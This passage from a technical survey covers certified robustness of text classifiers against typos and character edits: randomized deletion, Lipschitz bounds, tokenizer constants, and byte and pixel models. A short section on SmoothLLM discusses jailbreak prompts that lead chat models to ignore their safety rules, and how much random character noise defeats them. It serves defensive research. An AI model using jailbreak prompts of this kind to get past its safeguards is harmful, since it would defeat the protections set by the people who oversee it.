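| 99% | 68 | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 96.5% | 137 |
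| 99.9% | 692 | 83.7% | 688 |

The median radius is at or just below the maximum in every row, so for at least half of the files the vote was almost unanimous, and the deletion rate limited the radius more than the model did. This is possible because program files are long. Deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte file still leaves about 1,250 bytes, while deleting the same share of a 200-character text message would leave about one character.

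The smoothed model reached a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes with a few thousand model runs per file. Checking every file within that radius would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. To show that a 128-byte radius is useful, Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of detection rules on a second collection of files, VTFeed. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. The model did less well on VTFeed, where accuracy fell from 98.9% without smoothing to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97%, and to 86.9% at 99%.

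The classifier can also require fewer votes to call a file malicious, because malware authors want malicious files to pass as benign and have little reason to want the opposite. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, this change raised the median certified radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582 with the same accuracy.

A spam filter could use the same rule. Suppose it deletes 90% of the words and labels a message as spam if at least 10% of the copies look like spam. If all the copies of a message look like spam, the share stays above 10% after r word edits as long as 0.9ʳ is above 10%, which allows 21 word edits instead of 6. That covers 10 character edits of any kind. A legitimate message could have a radius of at most 1 word edit, but spammers have little to gain from getting legitimate mail blocked.

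### Results on text

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues deleted words and used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with a byte-level BPE tokenizer, as the base classifier, fine-tuned on texts with deleted words. SpamAssassin contains emails, LUN contains reliable and unreliable news, and SatNews contains real and satirical news. For each dataset, the table shows the deletion rate (80%, 90% or 95%) that Huang and colleagues highlight. The last two columns convert the median radius into character edits using the argument above.

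| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Deletion rate | Smoothed accuracy | Median radius (words) | Character edits, any | Character edits, spaces fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.84% | 80% | 93.33% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 90% | 88.26% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02% | 90% | 97.81% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 90% | 98.28% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
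| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 95% | 92.07% | 8 | 4 | 8 |

For a typical SpamAssassin email, the certificate covers any three character edits anywhere in the message. The method uses an unmodified subword tokenizer and lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Certification took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds per text on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset.

Text length does not explain all the differences. IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails, but their median radius is only a third as large. Single words may matter more in reviews, and most copies lose them, while many words in an email can point to spam. Raising the deletion rate on IMDB to 95% allows a radius of up to 13, but the median rose only to 3 because the votes were less one-sided.

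On short texts, raising the deletion rate soon stops helping. On AG-News, the median radius was 3 words at deletion rates of both 90% and 95%. At 99%, accuracy fell to 25.05%, about the same as guessing among the four topics. At that rate, a 38-word article loses every word 68% of the time, so the classifier's output on an empty text determines the vote. On SpamAssassin, a 99% deletion rate gave a median radius of 25 words with 84.19% accuracy.

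### A deletion rate that depends on length

Since long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, a single rate for all texts wastes part of the possible radius. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words n:

deletion rate = max(p₀, 1 − m/n).

Here p₀ is the minimum deletion rate, and m is the average number of words that remain in a long text. On IMDB, with p₀ = 90% and m = 23, a 230-word review loses 90% of its words and a 460-word review loses 95%. The largest possible radius is therefore roughly twice as large for the longer review.

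Deleting words at a higher rate from longer texts makes the proof harder. If an attacker inserts a word, the program deletes words from the edited text at a slightly higher rate than from the original. The two texts can still produce the same copies, but no longer with matching probabilities. The new proof groups the copies by how many words they keep and finds the worst-case distribution of votes among these groups. Its bounds depend only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence, so the program can check each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, such as two insertions and one substitution, without listing every possible edited text. This calculation takes less than 5% of the running time.

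A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. The table shows accuracy and the mean radius in words, with a radius of 0 for misclassified texts. Yelp contains business reviews with ratings from one to five stars.

| Dataset | No smoothing | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.25% | 58.57%, radius 0.75 | 56.98%, radius 0.99 | 56.22%, radius 0.77 |
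| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26%, radius 2.35 | 87.99%, radius 2.86 | 88.06%, radius 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81%, radius 5.03 | 97.73%, radius 6.25 | 96.93%, radius 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 98.20%, radius 4.94 | 97.88%, radius 5.65 | 95.09%, radius 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubled the mean radius on SpamAssassin and LUN. For a spam email with a radius of 12 words, the certificate covers six character edits of any kind. The median number of texts covered on SpamAssassin rose from about 10³⁹ to 10⁷³. Part of the gain comes from deleting more words from nearly all texts rather than from adapting to length. On LUN, accuracy fell by 3.1 points relative to CERT-ED, and AdaptDel+ did worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter of texts. Huang and colleagues suggest that its search for the best settings may be unstable.

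The improvement on Yelp is small. Smoothing lowers accuracy there by more than 10 points, and at least half of the reviews get no useful certificate. Choosing among five possible star ratings probably depends on details that most copies lose. Because an edit to a space counts as two word edits, a review with a radius of 1 word has no certificate against arbitrary typos.

### Padding to a fixed length

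Some smoothing methods replace tokens instead of deleting them, which requires inputs of equal length. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses random replacement to certify a safety filter that reads a text together with an image. The method replaces text tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the image, and a single certificate covers changes to both.

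To handle texts of different lengths, the method pads every text with empty tokens to a fixed maximum length. If an attacker appends three tokens, they replace three empty tokens and the original tokens keep their positions, so the padded text changes in exactly three places. A certificate for three replaced tokens therefore also covers three appended tokens, however long the original text is.

A typo in the middle of the text, however, can shift every later token. In the earlier padding example, a replacement certificate would have to allow six changed tokens to cover one wrong letter, and many more in a longer text.

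Delattre and colleagues certified an average of 3.07 appended tokens with their combined method. For replacements anywhere in the text, the average was only 0.33 tokens, or 1.02 without the image part. These budgets are small even though the voting rule strongly favours the "unsafe" answer they certify, flagging an input if more than about 0.005% of the copies look unsafe. Delattre and colleagues note that changing one or two words often makes an unsafe prompt safe, so a larger budget may not be possible for such prompts.

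Their certificate for appended text also relies on noise that affects only the end of the prompt, and it gives no protection against edits elsewhere. Even appended text can change an earlier token, as in the "pipeline" example, so the budget has to include any original tokens that change this way.

Another way to handle changes in length is to let tokens move but limit the total distance they travel. Text-CRS, a certification method from 2024, does this with padded word vectors. In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues calculate the distance it would have to allow to cover a deletion anywhere in a text. If an attacker deletes the first of 100 words, the other 99 each move one place forward and the empty slot moves 99 places to the end, a total of 198 places. The largest total that Text-CRS can certify for a text of that length is 100, and only when the classifier is completely confident.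 Its certificate therefore can't cover deletions or insertions at arbitrary positions in texts of more than two words.

Random deletion avoids the problem because the copies do not show where the remaining words were in the original text. If "house" and "it" are the only words left, the copy is the same whether or not an attacker inserted a word between them.

### SmoothLLM's guarantee

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence for chat models, also adds noise to raw text before tokenization. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to ignore its safety rules. The program makes several copies of the prompt, changes a set percentage of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on every copy. It then returns a response that matches the majority outcome, whether the jailbreak worked or failed.

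Unlike the guarantee for random deletion, its guarantee assumes that the harmful part of the prompt is "k-unstable", meaning it always stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. The program can then calculate how likely a random copy is to have at least k changes in that part, and from that how likely the majority is to be safe. No calculation on the model shows that the assumption is true.

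Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with jailbreaks built from 500 malicious requests. The jailbreaks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that a prompt with at least k random changes still works with probability at most ε. In one of their examples, a curve fitted to the Llama 2 results gives k = 6 for ε = 5%.

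The new assumption fits the data better, but the values of k and ε come from tests of particular jailbreak methods on particular models. A prompt from a new method could still work after more changes, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra say the assumption needs testing on more attacks and models. They also assume the attacker cannot adapt to the random copies. The result is therefore an estimate of how often the defence stops a known kind of prompt, rather than a certificate for every text within k edits.

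## Lipschitz bounds and the constant they need from the tokenizer

Randomized smoothing takes thousands of model runs per text, whereas a Lipschitz bound takes one. With m as the predicted class's lead, or margin, and L as the most that one edit can shrink it, the certified radius is

r = ⌊ m / L ⌋.

If m/L is a whole number, the last edit could produce a tie, so the certificate must stop one edit earlier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the kind of certificate that needs the least computation of any known, because the margin comes from the ordinary prediction. The difficulty is finding a valid L small enough to be useful.

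### A constant for each layer

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, computes L for convolutional networks that read characters. These networks represent text as a sequence of vectors, so the method uses an edit distance for vectors called ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). ERP has the same recursive form as Levenshtein distance but weights edits differently. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the total, and substituting one vector for another adds the norm of their difference. For example, the distance from (3, 5) to (5) is 3, obtained by deleting the 3. Substituting 5 for 3 and deleting the other 5 would give a larger total of 2 + 5 = 7.

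Each layer then gets a constant:

- For the embedding table, it is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. This covers all three kinds of edit.
- For a convolutional layer, it is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights, one term for each position in the filter. ReLU adds nothing, because it never increases a difference.
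- For the last layer, which sums over positions and scores the classes, it is the size of the difference between the two classes' weights.

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the functions' constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If the three constants are 1.5, 2 and 0.5, their product is 1.5, so each edit can shrink the margin by at most 1.5. A margin of 4 then gives a radius of 2 edits.

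### A gap for insertions and deletions

The constant for the convolutional layer is correct for substitutions. A substituted character appears in several windows of the filter, once at each filter position, so each weight counts once. An insertion or deletion also shifts the characters on one side of the edit relative to those on the other. The proof in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' paper bounds each filter position separately, using the best alignment of the two texts for that position, but a valid comparison has to use the same alignment for all positions.

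A small network shows that the theorem can fail. Its only filter is eight characters wide, with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The letter a has the embedding 1 and b has 0. The network applies ReLU to the filter's output for each window, including windows that overlap the ends of the text, and adds up the results. The embedding constant is 1 and the filter constant is 8, so by the theorem one edit should change the score by at most 8.

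The text "abababababababab" scores 32. Deleting its ninth letter lowers the score to 22, a change of 10. If a rival class has a fixed score of 23, the margin on the original text is 9 and the formula gives a radius of 1. But after this one deletion, the rival class has the higher score.

For a network with a single convolutional layer and no bias terms, a larger constant fixes the problem. This constant comes from pairing each window of the old text with one of the new text, leaving out the old window centred on the deleted letter. A filter weight i places from the centre is then applied to a shifted character in i of the pairs, and counts once more for the omitted window. In the example, this gives a limit of 24 per edit. For any filter q characters wide, multiplying the published constant by ⌊q/2⌋ + 1 is enough.

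Deeper networks need a different proof, because inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the ERP distance. The sequences (1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are at distance 0, but a filter with weights 1 and −1, followed by ReLU and a sum, gives them scores that differ by 1. This network therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the ERP distance.

### Training for a large margin

Brau and colleagues warn that the product of the layer constants is usually far too pessimistic for a normally trained network. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training. According to the method's analysis, the whole network then has a constant of 1, so the margin is directly a number of edits.

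Dividing after training would not change the certified radius of a ReLU network without bias terms, because it shrinks the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. Dividing during training prevents the optimizer from enlarging the margin simply by scaling up the weights, so the network has to learn features that differ between classes by more than an edit can change them.

This restriction lowers accuracy. On AG-News, the LipsLev network with the Euclidean norm (p = 2) classified 74.80% of clean texts correctly. Po-Sen Huang's group reached 89.5% with a normally trained character network and 87.6% with a network trained with IBP. The architectures differ, so the gap of 13 to 15 points is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to the restriction.

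Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested character-level networks on four datasets, including SST-2 and AG-News. These are the AG-News results for p = 2:

| Measure | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Correct on clean text | 74.80% |
| Correct under every single edit, by exhaustive checking | 62.07% |
| Certified by LipsLev at one edit | 38.80% |
| Certified by LipsLev at two edits | 13.93% |

With one character edit allowed, LipsLev certified about five-eighths as many texts as exhaustive checking did, but it was about four orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. Exhaustive checking may need more than 85,000 model runs for a single AG-News text with one edit, and nearly four billion with two edits. Insertions and deletions also make interval bound propagation (IBP) impractical.

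Despite the gap in the proof, exhaustive checking can confirm each certificate at one edit. At two edits such checking is not feasible, so the 13.93% figure depends on the theorem. With a single layer of filters five characters wide, for example, the safe constant is three times the published one. Certifying a text against one edit would then require a margin that LipsLev counts as enough for three. At most 13.93% of the AG-News texts, the share certified at two edits, could have such a margin.

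Random word deletion did better on the same dataset, but needed 5,000 model runs per text. *CERT-ED*'s median certificate on that dataset also covers one arbitrary character edit, with 93.33% accuracy.

### Putting the tokenizer into the formula

Abad Rocamora and colleagues identify tokenizers as an obstacle to extending their method to transformers, and call for a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer. This is the tokenizer constant from the earlier sections, written here as C. L now denotes the most that one token edit can shrink the margin.

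Suppose an attacker makes k character edits, one after another. Each moves the token sequence by at most C token edits, so all k together move it by at most kC. The margin therefore shrinks by at most kCL, and the certified radius in character edits is

r = ⌊ m / (L × C) ⌋.

A network that reads characters directly has C = 1, which gives the original formula. For a subword model, C can be large enough to reduce the certified radius to zero. If m/L is 4.5, the network tolerates any four token edits. But the toy tokenizer has C = 5 for "lower", and 4.5/5 is 0.9, which rounds down to a radius of 0 character edits. The table shows the radius for larger margins and other values of C.

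| Margin in token edits (m/L) | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 25.5 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The proof can cover most typos of a word even when the certified radius is 0. Of the 281 single edits to "lower", 257 are within four token edits, so the margin covers them. The other 24 insert a letter between l and o, as in "lxower", and are at distance 5. Tokenizing takes little compute, so a program can tokenize all 281 misspellings, run the network on just those 24, and certify the word at k = 1 if the answer never changes. This takes 25 model runs, including the one on the original word, instead of 282.

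The formula also requires an L that covers token insertions and deletions, not only substitutions or small movements of the embeddings at fixed positions.

### Global and local constants

A global constant holds for every text, while a local one holds only near the text being certified. Only a local constant is practical for the tokenizer. To certify a text against one typo, the margin would have to cover more than 12.3 million token edits under the refined global bound for GPT-2's merge table, compared with about 6 to 10 under the piece-length bound for ordinary English words.

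As with token deletion, a direct bound on the total avoids having to prove a constant for every intermediate text, and it can give a larger radius. Let D(k) be the largest token distance from x to any text within k edits. The answer is safe if

L × D(k) < m.

If an attacker types only one-byte letters and leaves spaces alone, the piece-length bound for "the lower house passed it" under GPT-2's pre-tokenizer is 8 tokens for one edit and 15 for two. When m/L is 15.5, dividing it by 8 and rounding down certifies only one edit. Using the two-edit bound directly certifies two, because 15 is less than 15.5.

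The network's constant can be local too. In LipsLev's embedding layer, a substitution always replaces a character of the original text, so the program can ignore distances between two characters that are both absent from it. The improvement may be small, because if the attacker can use a rare symbol whose vector is far from all the others, its distance from the characters in the text still counts. Restricting the characters the attacker can use would help more.

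### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Even with a small tokenizer constant, the formula needs a finite L for the network. According to Luo and colleagues' review, Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that standard self-attention has no finite L when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A one-dimensional example shows why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Suppose a position with the value q attends to two others, with the values R and −R. Their scores are qR and −qR, and the weighted average of their values is R × tanh(qR). With R = 100, raising q from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 0 to about 76, more than 7,000 times the change in q. The slope at q = 0 is R², so no single constant holds for every R.

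A real model has a finite vocabulary, so its embeddings are bounded. For this reason, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the need for bounded inputs as a minor restriction. It is minor if any finite constant will do, but a certificate needs a small one. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that local bounds for attention grow with vector size and sequence length. With bounded vectors, the constant grows as the square root of the number of tokens, according to a result cited in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), so a text of 400 tokens has a constant about twice that of a text of 100.

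The bound from the product rule grows exponentially with depth. Transformers use residual connections, which add a sublayer's output h(x) to its input x. If h has a Lipschitz constant of L, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + L. BERT's base version has 24 such connections, two in each of its 12 layers. Even if every h had a constant of 1, the product rule would give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

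### Transformers built to have a constant

Several designs replace the components that make the Lipschitz constant large or unbounded. Kim and colleagues' L2 attention scores two positions by the distance between their vectors instead of their dot product. LipsFormer (2023) uses the angle between the vectors, replaces the normalization layers and gives each residual branch a small weight. If h has a constant of 1, a weighted average such as (x + h(x))/2 also keeps the constant at 1, so the product of the layers' constants no longer doubles at every residual connection.

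These changes don't guarantee a small constant after training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that LipsFormer does not limit the weight matrices during training. It also notes that LipsFormer's official code may make a bound impossible, because the code uses zero for a small term meant to prevent division by values near zero.

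Their own method limits the weights after every training step. A matrix's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. One of their techniques reduces singular values that exceed a chosen limit and leaves the smaller ones almost unchanged. They also removed the usual normalization layers.

Keeping the Lipschitz constant small reduces accuracy. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a constant below 2 predicted 60% of the next tokens correctly on Shakespeare's works. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted 21.2% correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, and dividing any realistic margin by that number gives a radius of effectively 0.

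The model is probably much less sensitive than this bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so it operated far from the worst case allowed by the product. A tighter calculation might therefore help, but a certificate can use only a proven bound. Brau and colleagues report that no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

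All these constants measure changes in vectors, so insertions remain a problem. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) offers a partial workaround. Its design has a constant of 1 for the query position and a finite constant for the context, the tokens that the query attends to. It can compare contexts of different lengths because it treats each one as a probability distribution over vectors. Adding one token to 99 others changes only a hundredth of the distribution. If the vectors also encode each token's position, however, an early insertion changes nearly all of them.

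### A bound that leaves the tokenizer out

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, derive a bound for a transformer with one layer that looks close to the composed formula. Their paper is mainly about training on randomly split tokens. The theory section asks how far the output can move when an attacker changes the tokenization, and gives the limit

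γ = √2 ‖W‖ (d/(d − 1))² C₁ C₂ √k.

Here W is the embedding table, d is the number of coordinates per token, C₁ and C₂ come from the attention block and the layers after it, and k is the number of token changes.

The proof multiplies a bound for the embedding step by a bound for the rest of the network. The embedding step represents each token as a column with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Substituting a token changes one column by √2, so k substitutions change the whole input by at most √(2k). The embedding table multiplies the change by at most ‖W‖, and the rest of the network multiplies it by at most (d/(d − 1))² C₁C₂.

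Steger and colleagues explicitly leave the tokenizer out of the proof. Their attacker keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split, for example from "revolution" to re|v|ol|ution. An attacker limited to typing characters cannot produce such a non-canonical split. The theorem does not cover how many tokens a typo changes, so k cannot stand for a number of character edits.

The embedding step also fails for the attack it is meant to cover. The step counts substitutions, but splitting a token adds tokens and shifts all the later ones. Suppose each word of "the lower house passed it" is one token and the attacker splits "lower" into low|er. The paper's distance counts 1 for each inserted token and 0 for each deletion, so the two versions are at distance 2 and the input should move by at most √4 = 2. But four columns now hold a different token, and the sixth column holds a token instead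 of padding. If padding is represented by zeros, the input moves by √(4 × 2 + 1) = 3.

Counting changed positions instead of edits would fix this step, but the resulting value can be large. A typo near the start of a 100-token text can change about 100 positions, which gives √200, or about 14, for a single edit.

The theorem as stated also omits the number of tokens, n, from the formula for C₁. In the proof, n multiplies the sizes of the attention weights, so for a text of 100 tokens, that term in the theorem is 100 times too small.

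The theorem also does not provide a radius. It bounds the largest change in each text's output only on average over a dataset, while a certificate must compare the change for one text with that text's margin. The inequalities in the proof apply to each text separately, so a corrected version could certify a text whenever its margin exceeded √2 γ. The factor √2 allows for one class's score falling while another's rises. Steger and colleagues do not compute γ for any model, and a usable version would also need the tokenizer constant, a valid treatment of insertions and a bound that stays small over many layers.

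## Choosing or training a model that tolerates re-segmentation

Every proof method depends on the model as well as the tokenizer. A Lipschitz certificate needs a large margin, randomized smoothing needs a strong majority vote, and exhaustive checking needs the same answer on every edited text. A developer can choose a model without a subword vocabulary, or keep the subword tokenizer and train the model to handle the token sequences that typos produce.

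### Characters and bytes as input

For a model that reads single characters, as the LipsLev networks do, one character edit is one edit to the input sequence, so the tokenizer constant is 1. For a model that reads bytes, it is at most 4, because UTF-8 uses up to four bytes per character. The cost depends on the edit:

| Character edit | Byte edits |
|---|---|
| replace e with a | 1 |
| replace e with é | 2 |
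| delete a typical Chinese character | 3 |
| insert a typical emoji | 4 |

These limits hold for every text and after any number of earlier edits, so the proof doesn't require examining pieces or merge tables. If m/L is 4.5 byte edits, the certificate covers four character edits when the attacker can type only one-byte characters, and one when the attacker can type any character.

The disadvantage of using one token per byte is longer sequences. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models on 100 billion tokens each, which came to about 471 gigabytes of text with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2 but 100 gigabytes with one token per byte. The same text is therefore nearly five times as long in bytes as in Gemma 2 tokens, and attention, which compares positions in pairs, makes about 22 times as many comparisons.

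Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, compared subword and byte models with 24 layers. The subword model ran 3.6 times as fast as the byte model and trained 3.2 times as fast, with about half the memory. A byte model's longer sequences also weaken Lipschitz bounds. If the bound for attention grows with the square root of the number of positions, it is about 2.2 times as large for the byte sequence, which offsets part of the byte model's gain from its smaller tokenizer constant.

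### Patches bring the boundaries back

Many recent byte models group bytes into patches to save computation. A small encoder reads the bytes, a large transformer processes one vector per patch, and a decoder turns the results back into bytes. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, while H-Net learns where to put patch boundaries during training.

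Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, describe H-Net's rule. The network computes a vector for each byte and compares neighbouring vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The boundary probability is

p = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

and the network places a boundary wherever p is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.02 gives p = 0.49 and no boundary, while −0.02 gives p = 0.51 and a boundary. A tiny change in the vectors can therefore add a patch and move every later patch by one place.

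Re-segmentation still happens here, but inside the network. The tokenizer constant stays between 1 and 4, and the difficulty is now the Lipschitz constant L. The network's output can jump when p crosses 0.5, and no finite L bounds a jump. In interval bound propagation (IBP), any position whose interval for p includes 0.5 may or may not have a boundary, so ten such positions give 1,024 possible segmentations. Randomized smoothing on the raw text avoids the problem because it treats the whole network as a black box.

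One edit can also affect more distant text in an H-Net than in a subword model. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer ensures that a letter inserted inside one word doesn't change the tokens of other words. An H-Net has no such rule, and its encoder passes information along the text, so the same letter can change the vectors of later bytes and therefore the boundaries in later words.

A fixed rule for placing patch boundaries would limit how many patches an edit can change. Edman and Fraser's patch models use spaces as boundaries, so an edit changes at most two patches into two others, for the same reason that it changes at most two words. However, the model then can't learn its own boundaries, and the rule doesn't suit languages written without spaces. Patches of a fixed number of bytes are worse, for the same reason that ruled out fixed blocks in random deletion.

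### Evidence on byte models

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. The models share the same architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables, and the same starting values and mix of training data. One uses the byte vocabulary of ByT5, an earlier Google model, and the others use tokenizers from well-known language models. They chose simple questions that most of the models answered correctly, such as one about the capital of France, and native speakers of five languages then altered the questions in realistic ways.

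The table shows what share of its accuracy each model lost on the altered questions. "Noise" includes typos, missing spaces, scanning errors and lookalike characters. The last column averages over further categories, such as scientific notation. TokenMonster is a tokenizer that looks ahead before choosing a token, and Comma is a BPE tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | All categories |
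|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Comma | 5% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Mean of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

The byte model degraded least on English spelling and grammar errors, but on English noise it did no better than the model with GPT-2's tokenizer and worse than the one with Comma's. Overall, it tied with three subword models and did worse than the TokenMonster model. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute TokenMonster's result to its consistency, since it treats "hello" the same with or without a leading space, while many tokenizers have a separate token for each. The bounds in the earlier sections cover BPE, WordPiece and Unigram, so a certificate for a TokenMonster model would need a new tokenizer constant.

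Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the byte model saw much less text than the others. That probably doesn't explain its robustness score, because the researchers retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount didn't account for the differences in robustness. Model size also made little difference. Three models with the same Llama tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively.

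The largest losses came from decorative Unicode characters, such as circled letters. The 14 models lost 53% of their accuracy on average, but the one using the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, lost only 11%. Its normalizer applies NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces decorative letters with plain ones. The network therefore receives exactly the same input before and after such an edit, which proves that the edit can't change the output. But NFKC can also make an edit larger. It expands one Arabic ligature into an 18-character phrase, so a character model behind this normalizer has a tokenizer constant of at least 18 unless the attacker's alphabet excludes such symbols.

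Bao and colleagues tested whether converting a subword model to bytes makes it more robust. They turned Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion) into H-Nets by distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The student first learned to turn bytes into vectors like the teacher's token embeddings, then to match the teacher's predictions, and finally to place boundaries where the teacher's tokenizer does. At this stage it read bytes but still predicted tokens, and a further stage trained it to produce bytes as well.

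They then altered the questions in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, in five ways. Their robustness score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remains:

100 × (accuracy on altered text − 25%) / (accuracy on clean text − 25%).

The Llama teacher scored 59.7, the student that reads bytes and predicts tokens scored 59.1, and the student that reads and predicts bytes scored 55.4. For Qwen, the corresponding scores were 68.3, 65.8 and 53.4. Reading bytes therefore gave no overall advantage, and the students that also predicted bytes did clearly worse.

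A likely explanation is that the students nearly always ended a patch just before a space. When the researchers put spaces between letters, the model made a patch of every letter, and when they deleted characters, including spaces, it lost the cues it relied on. Penalizing boundaries at spaces reduced the accuracy lost to noise from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 58.5%. Because these students learned to imitate a tokenizer, the results may not apply to an H-Net trained from scratch.

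Bao and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama teacher and the token-predicting student on altered text:

| HellaSwag accuracy | Subword, before | Byte input, before | Subword, after | Byte input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 73.8% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Spaces between letters | 46.6% | 48.8% | 46.6% | 56.1% |
| Deleted characters | 52.0% | 52.3% | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| Repeated characters | 49.1% | 48.7% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
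| Random capitals | 53.8% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 56.4% |
| All capitals | 69.1% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 67.7% |

The byte-input model improved a lot on spaced-out letters, while the subword model did not improve at all. On deleted and repeated characters, which are closest to ordinary typos, the subword model improved more and ended slightly ahead. For those edits, training on altered text mattered much more than the choice between bytes and tokens.

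### Knowing the letters and ignoring a change

Edman and Fraser tested a different ability, character manipulation. Their benchmark, CUTE, includes tasks such as inserting a letter into a word. They trained models from scratch with the same depth but different arrangements of byte-level and word-level layers. They then continued training either on CUTE examples alone or on ordinary text with 1% CUTE examples mixed in. The table shows the larger models, which have 24 layers and about 400 million parameters. Speeds are relative to the pure byte model.

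| Model | CUTE training only | Mixed training | Speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on bytes | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 |
| Byte and word layers alternating, 18 on words | 91.8% | 44.3% | 1.87 |
| One byte layer, 18 word layers, 5 byte layers | 92.0% | 17.8% | 1.87 |
| Subword | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.62 |

The pure byte model was the most accurate in both settings. The arrangement in the third row, which most closely resembles the Byte Latent Transformer, did worse than the subword model after mixed training. In smaller models, byte-level attention mattered most. A 12-layer model with ten word-level layers averaged 0.1% on CUTE. The average rose to 44.0% when attention in those layers worked on bytes, but only to 2.6% when the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, worked on bytes instead.

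These results provide little evidence about how models handle typos. Inserting a letter on request requires a model to represent individual letters, while a robust classifier has to give the same answer when a letter changes. A model that represents every letter can recognize "lowar" as a misspelling of "lower", but it can also change its answer because of the typo. On general benchmarks, the small pure byte model averaged 41.2% and the subword model 42.4%, so the byte model's better knowledge of letters did not make it a better language model overall.

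### Text as an image

Pixel models do not use a text vocabulary. A program draws the text as an image, cuts it into patches and passes them to a transformer. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared PIXEL, one such model, with BERT, which learned from broadly similar English text. They fine-tuned both on clean examples and tested them with simulated typing errors on two tasks, SST-2 and MNLI. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

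At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's token sequences were about 30% longer than on clean text, while PIXEL's patch sequences were about 1% shorter. BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy on SST-2 and 23.7% on MNLI. PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. But a small loss does not mean high accuracy:

| Model | SST-2 clean | SST-2, 40% typos | MNLI clean | MNLI, 40% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXEL | 85.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 57.8% |
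| BERT | 92.3% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% | 86.1% | 83.2% | 67.2% |

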